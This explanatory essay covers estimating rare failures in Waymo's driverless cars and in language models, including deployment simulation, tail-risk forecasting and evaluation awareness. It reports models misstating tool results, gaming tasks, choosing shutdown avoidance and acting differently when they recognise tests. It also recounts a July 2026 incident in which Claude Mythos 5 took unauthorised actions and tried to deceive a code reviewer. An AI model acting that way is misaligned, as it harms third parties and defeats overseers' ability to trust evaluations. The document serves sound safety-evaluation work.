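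The reduction is 100 per cent in all three, but the evidence for it is much stronger in some than in others. In Los Angeles, drivers who crashed at the benchmark rate would have had about ten serious-injury crashes, so having none is very hard to explain by luck. In Atlanta they would have had about two, so having none can't by itself show that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries there, although their record elsewhere gives good reason to expect it.

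Less serious crashes are more common, so a difference in their rate can be detected sooner. The figures imply that Waymo's cars had seven crashes with any reported injury in Atlanta, where the benchmark predicts about 56. Fatal crashes are even harder to assess than serious-injury crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in them.

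### Which miles and crashes count

The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited for a separate comparison. The 95 per cent figure therefore can't support a claim about freeways, however large the total mileage grows.

The comparison also has limits on surface streets. Waymo's current cities get little or no snow. The benchmark accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. Most of the analysis combines every software version the company has used, so it describes the fleet's history better than it describes the current version.

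Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle. Police databases treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the figures leave out crashes that a Waymo car causes between other vehicles. Waymo may still have to report those crashes to NHTSA, so an assessor who wants to know about all the harm the cars cause would need to check those reports too.

Some of the choices make Waymo look less safe relative to human drivers. For example, its count includes crashes that were other drivers' fault, and it doesn't adjust the human serious-injury rate for crashes not reported to the police.

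Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether each new software version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash comparison afterwards as a check, and doesn't present it as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, they sometimes concluded that they were in the bus's way.

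Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known violation came on 22 September. By 14 November the fault had led to 12 citations but no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a single media report. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a bus and passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week.

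This is a sensible use of mileage. If the cars have had many chances to make a mistake and one instance reaches the news, there are probably others that did not. But if the fault arrived with the August release, as Waymo reported, the 100 million miles driven by July could not have revealed it or ruled it out.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence here, although it passes two of the three checks. The situation certainly occurred, since Waymo's chief safety officer told a local station that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). Someone would almost certainly have recorded a collision with a child. The evidence fails the second check because passing a stopped bus hurts somebody only if a child is in the way at that moment. If one in 1,000 violations led to a collision, 12 violations would still pass without one 98.8 per cent of the time, so the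 likelihood ratio is 1.01.

Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA's defects office asked the company about a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 violations. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reported that five of them happened after Waymo wrote to reassure the district on 5 November. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but a missing update can't explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining.

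On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had fixed the problem. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported finishing the repair (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Waymo has responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). This could be good evidence that later changes worked, but it needs the same checks. The period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation depends on a police officer or a camera catching the car. Waymo could settle much of the doubt by publishing the number of encounters each month and how many its cars got wrong, based on its own recordings.

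### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

The invented shuttle has never encountered a flood, but an empty Waymo car did on 20 April 2026. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. This is the only event in the chronology of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), although the affected systems date back to March 2022.

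Four years without a listed event probably meant that the cars seldom met deep water on faster roads. Reading those years as evidence that the cars could handle it would have been a mistake. After the event, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where such floods were more likely while it worked on a permanent fix. If no more cars drive into floods, that will be evidence that the restrictions work, but little evidence of what a car would do if it met deep water anyway.

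Closed freeway lanes are a different case, because the cars failed at them repeatedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates of the 13 incidents behind the June 2026 recall. One car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some had failed to recognise the construction zone, and some may have recognised it but given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All 13 incidents fell on three days, as one might expect when many cars run the same software and meet the same closures.

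Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars then had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The second recall Rivers describes was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them by hand. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles. The hand-signal fault resembles the school-bus one because a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed both.

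Public records do not show how often these situations occurred in Waymo's training, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars failed because training had rarely exercised a situation or because the software handled it badly despite plenty of examples. The cars certainly encountered school buses often in service, and Waymo attributed the school bus fault to a software change. It would be wrong to present every one of these recalls as proof of a gap in the training data.

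### An imminent hazard without a collision

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Another car had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars slow all the lanes behind them.

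Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the incident near the Highway 101 construction site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rivers reports that Waymo made the same point in its recall documents about all 11 incidents that autumn.

The company and the regulator agree on the facts. Eleven incursions without a collision put the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a collision at 24 per cent per incursion, even if the incidents were independent. The record is therefore compatible with a collision in nearly one in four incursions, but also with one in 10,000. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless incursions, and a regulator should not want to wait for that many.

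The DMV also knew that workers and equipment were present and that cars had continued to enter closed lanes after a software update. Workers may also be less careful around traffic in a lane that they believe is closed. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* raises this danger in connection with traffic breaks. Waymo's cars are evidently good at avoiding collisions, which suggests that the chance per incursion is well below 24 per cent. But most of the evidence for this comes from surface streets, where speeds are lower and people on foot expect cars.

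This evidence seems to justify the finding of a hazard. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, so repeatedly entering a lane full of workers is a hazard even if nobody has been hurt yet.

### How a good average and a dangerous fault fit together

Waymo argues that if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people face, their crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers'. This likelihood argument works for challenges that are common and often lead to crashes, such as another driver running a red light. At the benchmark rate for human drivers, Waymo's cars would have had 404 crashes with other vehicles at intersections in which any injury was reported, and they had 15.

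The argument fails for a fault that rarely causes a crash. The fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks that produced the 12 school-bus citations, or a little under one citation per million miles. If one in 1,000 of these violations led to a serious injury, the fault would add less than 0.001 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which is under half a per cent of the human benchmark. Ten times as many violations would add about 4 per cent.

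Waymo's cars could therefore easily have 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes and still have a school-bus fault that needed fixing at once. The overall figure is useful to passengers choosing between a Waymo car and an average human driver on city streets. But a parent at a bus stop needs to know how often the car drives on too early, and the overall figure contains almost no information about that. It contains even less about the risk to freeway workers, because the comparison leaves out freeways.

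Waymo's recalls don't show that human drivers would have been safer overall. An account that lists only the recalls would be as misleading as one that gives only Waymo's average safety record.

### Near misses and rule violations

A violation that hurts nobody is still a failure, and it is usually much more common than an injury. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, wrongly passes one in 1,000 of them, and hits somebody on one in 1,000 of those passes. It will commit about three violations a week and cause about one collision every six years.

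Now its developers install a fix. If the fix did nothing, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of a week without violations, so a single clean week is fair evidence that it helped. To get equally strong evidence from collisions alone, the developers would have to wait 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, without a collision. The main reason to count violations is that they can show that something is wrong, or that a repair has worked, before anybody is hurt.

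Records of violations are useful only if the developers also count the encounters that went well. Three violations in 30 encounters and three in 3,000 are very different results, and before the Challenger launch, people who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings missed the effect of cold. If a trained specialist takes over from a self-driving car before a mistake has any consequences, the developers need to record the takeovers and work out what would have happened without them, because otherwise a car that can't drive by itself can get a perfect safety record in a supervised test.

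The number of recorded near misses also depends on how hard people look for them. An operator that installs better cameras may record twice as many with no change in its driving, while one that punishes staff for reporting problems may record fewer. The developers can estimate how many near misses go unrecorded by having reviewers watch a random sample of encounters in full, including those that triggered no alarm.

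Fewer violations don't always mean less danger. A fix could eliminate nine in ten violations but leave the ones in which a child is crossing. Developers therefore need to record how close each event came to causing harm, for instance by logging the car's speed and its distance from the nearest person. Unless they understand what kept an event from getting worse, they should not treat the remaining distance as a safety margin, which is the mistake officials made with the O-rings.

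For the town shuttle, a useful log would include every contradictory hand signal, whether the shuttle obeyed, whether it stayed stopped, how near the worker was and whether a remote operator helped. Some other failures give no warning, so a log like this would be of little use for predicting them. The value that later overflowed on Ariane 5 never came near its limit on Ariane 4, so there were no near misses to record.

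## Estimating rare misbehaviour in language models

Counting failures is harder for a language model than for a vehicle, partly because a model's inputs vary more. The town shuttle drives one route, and its developers could sort 40,000 encounters into 600 types. A chatbot's users can type anything, in any language, after any earlier conversation, and nobody has a complete list of the types of input.

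Deployed models also handle far more queries than anyone can test. A test set typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per 1,000 queries, which at a billion queries a day is three million daily failures.

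Unlike the shuttle, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tries to reduce all these difficulties by testing a new model on conversations that people have already had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this *deployment simulation* and describe five steps:

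1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a method for detecting each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
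5. After release, apply the same methods to real conversations with the new model. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

The shuttle's developers could similarly run a new version of its software on recorded encounters. The main advantage is that the conversations contain situations in roughly their real proportions, so developers don't have to list them or estimate how often each occurs. They still need a list of misbehaviours, or an audit that can find new ones.

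Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered unsuitable responses to users, such as harassment or reinforcing delusions. The other nine mostly covered dishonest or evasive conduct, such as when the model claimed to have finished work it had not done. Another model graded each response.

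The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, API use and any conversation with an attached file. Strictly speaking, the forecasts apply only to the ChatGPT use that remained.

### The accuracy of the forecasts

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, which are real messages that had previously led a model to misbehave. Across nine categories and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54 per cent).

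Those 13 cases are a small sample, and nobody could have picked them out before release, because the selection depends on how much the rates later changed. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses among the 13 were in the extremism category, where every version had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so they couldn't show whether the next version was better or worse.

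Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried the simplest possible forecast, which was that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. These are five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
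| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation was very accurate in the first two rows, but the old rate was a better predictor in the other three. Across all 20 categories, the simulation scored better than assuming unchanged rates in 11, but its average score was slightly worse.

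The forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is an advantage because developers most need to know about large changes. However, they have to act on the forecast without knowing which categories will change substantially.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast predicted a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled, to about 21 times the predicted level. A developer relying on this forecast, who had decided to release the model only if the rate was below 10 per 100,000, would have gone ahead.

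To find the cause of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This gave them the right mix of conversations, but most of the largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated responses with different software from the real ones. They have since corrected this.

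The researchers settled their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, which makes the comparison more trustworthy, but they had revised the forecasts after the model's release, when they made the simulation more realistic. The original forecasts did not beat the challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The margin was significant in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but that analysis included corrections the researchers made after seeing the results, so they don't treat it as confirmation.

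A forecast can match the outcome even when both are wrong, because the same grading method produced both. If that method misses half of all false statements about tools, both figures could be half the true rate. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and they may miss more of it if future models reason less openly.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. The researchers tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. This is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a developer's figures for chat.

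### What a simulation leaves out

Suppose a model fails catastrophically in one conversation in 10 million. The chance that the failure appears at least once in a simulation of a million conversations is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

If a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations, testers would need to run about 30 million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. If people had a billion conversations a day with the model, the failure would occur about 100 times a day.

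Someone also has to notice the failure. When Williams and colleagues planned their search for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. They would need about 157 million conversations for the one-in-10-million failure to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least ten times.

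The evidence that the audit works is also thin. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran this check afterwards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's practical limit at one in 200,000 messages, so it can't be expected to measure rarer behaviours. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke failures.

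More conversations would not help with new uses. If a release gives a model its first access to people's bank accounts, no old conversation contains a request to use that access to move money. The situation never appears in the simulation, just as floods never appear in the shuttle's records. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the method can cope with a sudden change in what models can do.

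The mix of conversations also changes when no new tool is introduced. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Using only the most recent conversations might make forecasts more accurate, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation.

Agents are particularly hard to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm its developers want to forecast. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff.

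The researchers checked the simulation's realism by showing a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. At first the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. But the original session is less helpful if the new model takes a very different path, which may happen when an agent misbehaves in a new way.

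### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The researchers call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two queries with probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both look safe if testers try them once, but the first is much more worrying.

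Testers can often measure these probabilities without waiting for a failure. A model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Testers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular dangerous answer to find the chance of getting exactly that answer. This calculation misses other wordings of the same answer. To include them, testers have to sample many responses to each query, which takes more computation.

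The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The theory allows three shapes for the extreme end of a distribution, and the researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel. For large $n$ this leads to

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

Testers estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries. In this invented example, the left-hand side halves each time $n$ increases tenfold:

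| One query in | $-\ln p_n$ | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

Averaged over all queries, this curve gives about nine failures per million. A test that tries 1,000 queries once each has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a failure, but 100,000 queries in real use have a 60 per cent chance. Testers who only counted failures would probably see none, but they could detect the risk in advance by measuring the probabilities of failure.

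Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands.

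A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of the riskiest ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also forecast whether a *system prompt*, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would make the model choose options such as avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points when no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a forecast is most needed. The model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may behave differently when it can act freely.

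The method requires the test queries to come from the same distribution as the queries in real use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, as they may when people who want a dangerous answer keep changing their queries until one works. They checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a million-fold increase.

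The curve's accuracy also depends on whether the riskiest query in a billion follows the pattern set by the riskiest in a thousand. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase that no test query contains, the ten highest probabilities may show no sign of it. Testers also have to name the behaviour in advance, so they can't use the method to find unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour.

### Outputs too rare to sample

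Some systems always choose the most likely next token. A given prompt then always produces the same answer, so its elicitation probability is either zero or one, and there are no small probabilities to extrapolate from. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate what share of prompts would make a small model produce a particular token, when that share is too small to find by trying prompts at random.

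One approach to estimating how often a language model will produce a chosen rare token is to search for prompts that produce it, then use importance sampling to correct for having searched. Another is to run the model on ordinary prompts, record the scores it calculates for candidate tokens, and fit a distribution to those scores to estimate how often the chosen token would score highest. Both did better than random sampling, and the search did best.

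These prompts were artificial, as Jones and colleagues note, which makes the problem easier. To correct for the search, researchers need to know how likely each prompt would have been without it. They can calculate this for prompts they generate by a known rule, but nobody knows the exact probability of a real conversation.

Williams and colleagues suggest extending deployment simulation in a similar way, by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong. They leave this to future work and cite several studies that could help, including Wu and Hilton's and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper by Angell, Singhal and colleagues. They warn that even with this extension, old conversations may not reveal the risks created by new abilities.

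### Models that recognise tests

To find out how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1 per cent for simulated deployments. Traditional tests were often recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions.

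A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during its tasks for statements that it was being tested. In two groups of tests designed to reveal misconduct, such statements appeared in 1.2 per cent of cases in one group and 26.8 per cent in the other, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

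If a model can recognise tests, estimates of how often it misbehaves can be badly distorted. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 98.9 per cent of test conversations, testers will measure a rate of 0.011 per cent. If it mistakes 5.38 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in real use will be 0.946 per cent, which is 86 times higher. If testers used a simulation that the model took for a test only 5.1 per cent of the time, they would measure 0.949 per cent, very close to the rate in real use.

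Replaying real conversations therefore avoids much of the problem, but only for fairly common situations. To study a rare or new situation, testers usually have to construct it, and models can often recognise constructed situations.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had given seven models a challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs, and had deliberately left them with internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

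Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive a person who had to approve the change. A reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. If the runs were independent, the data would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 10 to 36 per cent in this setting, but they were not fully independent because one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

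A high failure rate in one setting can be almost invisible in a large collection of records. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for similar cases in about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and related work. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

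A search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, or about one in 120 million. The first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access or similar signs, and the rate among those was one in 2.3 million. An earlier search covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The rate rises as the search narrows to settings where a model could do this kind of harm. None of these figures is comparable with the 21 per cent at AISI, which came from a different test and also counted less severe actions.

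### Predicting conduct in an unusual setting

Nobody could have predicted AISI's result from ordinary conversations. Users almost never spend hours attacking a practice network with a chatbot whose filters are off, so a simulation of ordinary chat would have given that situation practically no weight. Good conduct in chat also may not carry over to agentic tasks.

AISI had more relevant evidence from earlier models, which it had tested with internet access after judging the risk acceptable. In effect, it relied on those models' safety record when testing newer ones. It now says it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models became more capable, and had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be.

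The general kind of misconduct was easier to predict than its rate. AISI thinks very hard tasks encourage models to look for solutions that break the rules. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed to succeed without doing so.

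In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. An assessor who relied on its answers would have expected much better behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

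AISI still can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The incident shows that it can happen, and that it happens fairly often in this setting, but 43 runs of one test aren't enough to estimate the rate for customers who use different tools with the filters on.

### Better conduct or better recognition

Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

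A lower attack rate in simulation doesn't show on its own that a model is safer in real use. Suppose an old model attacks in 20 per cent of simulated runs and a new one in 5 per cent. Training may have reduced the new model's rate to 5 per cent everywhere. Alternatively, the new model may recognise three-quarters of the runs as tests, behave well in all of those, and still attack in 20 per cent of the others. Either would give a rate of 5 per cent in simulation, but in the second case the rate in real use could be as high as 20 per cent.

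Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on a simulated version of one of its own incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. In every case, the model acted harmfully only after stating that its surroundings were simulated. Because they were, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

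Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that nobody in a situation was real. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. This seems right, because a model might be safe if it did harm only when it had good reason to think nobody was real, but a model that decides this on poor grounds can make the same mistake about real people.

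Models appear to be recognising tests more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported evidence from inside the model that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader doesn't know whether the audit makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

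Developers could investigate by randomly assigning runs to two versions of the same scenario, one with details that give away the test and one without. If the new model in the example no longer recognised the test, it would attack in about 5 of 100 runs if its conduct had improved, and in about 20 if it had behaved better only because it recognised the test. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't would be less reliable, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The hardest part is making the scenario convincing without giving the model access to real people.

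## Restricting, detecting and proving where evidence is missing

Some situations remain untested however carefully developers choose their scenarios. The operator can keep the system away from such a situation by narrowing the operational design domain. The developers can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks during use whether the system is in conditions it can handle and, if not, hands control to a simpler fallback. They can also try to prove mathematically how the system will respond. Restriction lowers $p(s)$, how often the situation occurs, in the sum that gives the overall failure rate. Monitoring and proof limit $f(s)$, how often the system fails in that situation.

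### Keeping the system out

The town shuttle's operator might close the underpass whenever heavy rain is forecast, much as Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways. The operator then only has to claim that the shuttle will almost never encounter a flood, rather than that it can handle one.

That claim needs evidence too. An underpass can flood on a dry day if a water main bursts. If floods would otherwise affect one trip in 10,000 and the rain rule prevents 99 per cent of those encounters, the shuttle will still encounter a flood on one trip in a million. On that trip, it has to detect that it has left its domain and stop safely.

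It also has to do so in time. If water becomes visible only 10 metres away, the shuttle can't stop for it at 40 km/h but can at 30 km/h, when it needs about 8.5 metres. A lower speed limit on the approach is therefore part of the safety argument. The developers also have to show that the stop is safe, for example that it doesn't throw standing passengers to the floor.

A simple sensor can check whether a system is within a temperature limit. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that recognising the boundary is much harder for a learned component. People describe the domain in terms such as rain and road layout, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works may not match the description. In their example, an object detector labelled a piece of street art as a bus. A network may also cope with fog that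 troubles a human driver but fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the network to find out where it works, but are unsure how feasible this is.

Restriction can also achieve less than it seems to. Suppose 40 of the shuttle's 50 contradictory hand signals came from planned roadworks, and the operator now suspends the service wherever roadworks are planned. That leaves ten encounters per million trips, mostly with police officers and emergency crews. If the evidence from all 50 encounters still applies, the upper bound on the failure rate stays at 5.8 per cent, and the worst-case contribution of hand signals falls from 2.9 to 0.58 failures per million trips. But police officers may signal differently from road workers, so perhaps only the ten similar encounters should count. In that case the bound rises to 26 per cent and the worst-case contribution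 is 2.6 per million, only slightly below the original 2.9. The restriction has probably made the shuttle safer, but the operator can claim only a small part of the improvement.

Closing the underpass reduces service. It also stops the operator from collecting new evidence there, so the operator needs staged tests if it wants to reopen the route in the rain.

### What a monitor can watch

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by what they check, and apply the distinction to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. For the shuttle, the types would be:

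| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether conditions are within the stated limits | A rain gauge |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether an input differs from the training data | A detector that flags unusual camera images |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether this particular model is likely to be wrong | A check for objects that vanish between frames |

A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and get familiar ones wrong, so detecting unfamiliarity is only a rough substitute for detecting errors. A driverless shuttle that stopped for anything unfamiliar, such as a pedestrian's unusual hat, would stop too often to be useful, and it would still miss its mistakes in ordinary scenes.

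### One detector, step by step

A common way to detect unfamiliar inputs uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, taking the cloud's shape into account. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested a simple version that works as follows:

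1. Run familiar inputs through a trained network and record the internal numbers, or *features*, that it computes for each one.
2. Calculate the features' average, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new input with features $z$, calculate the score $S(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$.
4. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold, which developers often set so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass.

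Suppose the detector uses only two features, the brightness of the whole scene and of the road. Each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If the features follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent threshold is about 6. A dark road in a dark underpass, with both features at −1.5, scores 2.4 and passes. A bright road in a dark underpass, at −1.5 and +1.5, is just as far from the average in a straight line but scores 45. The detector would therefore flag floodwater that reflects the sky but pass muddy water as dark as asphalt, which would also score 2.4.

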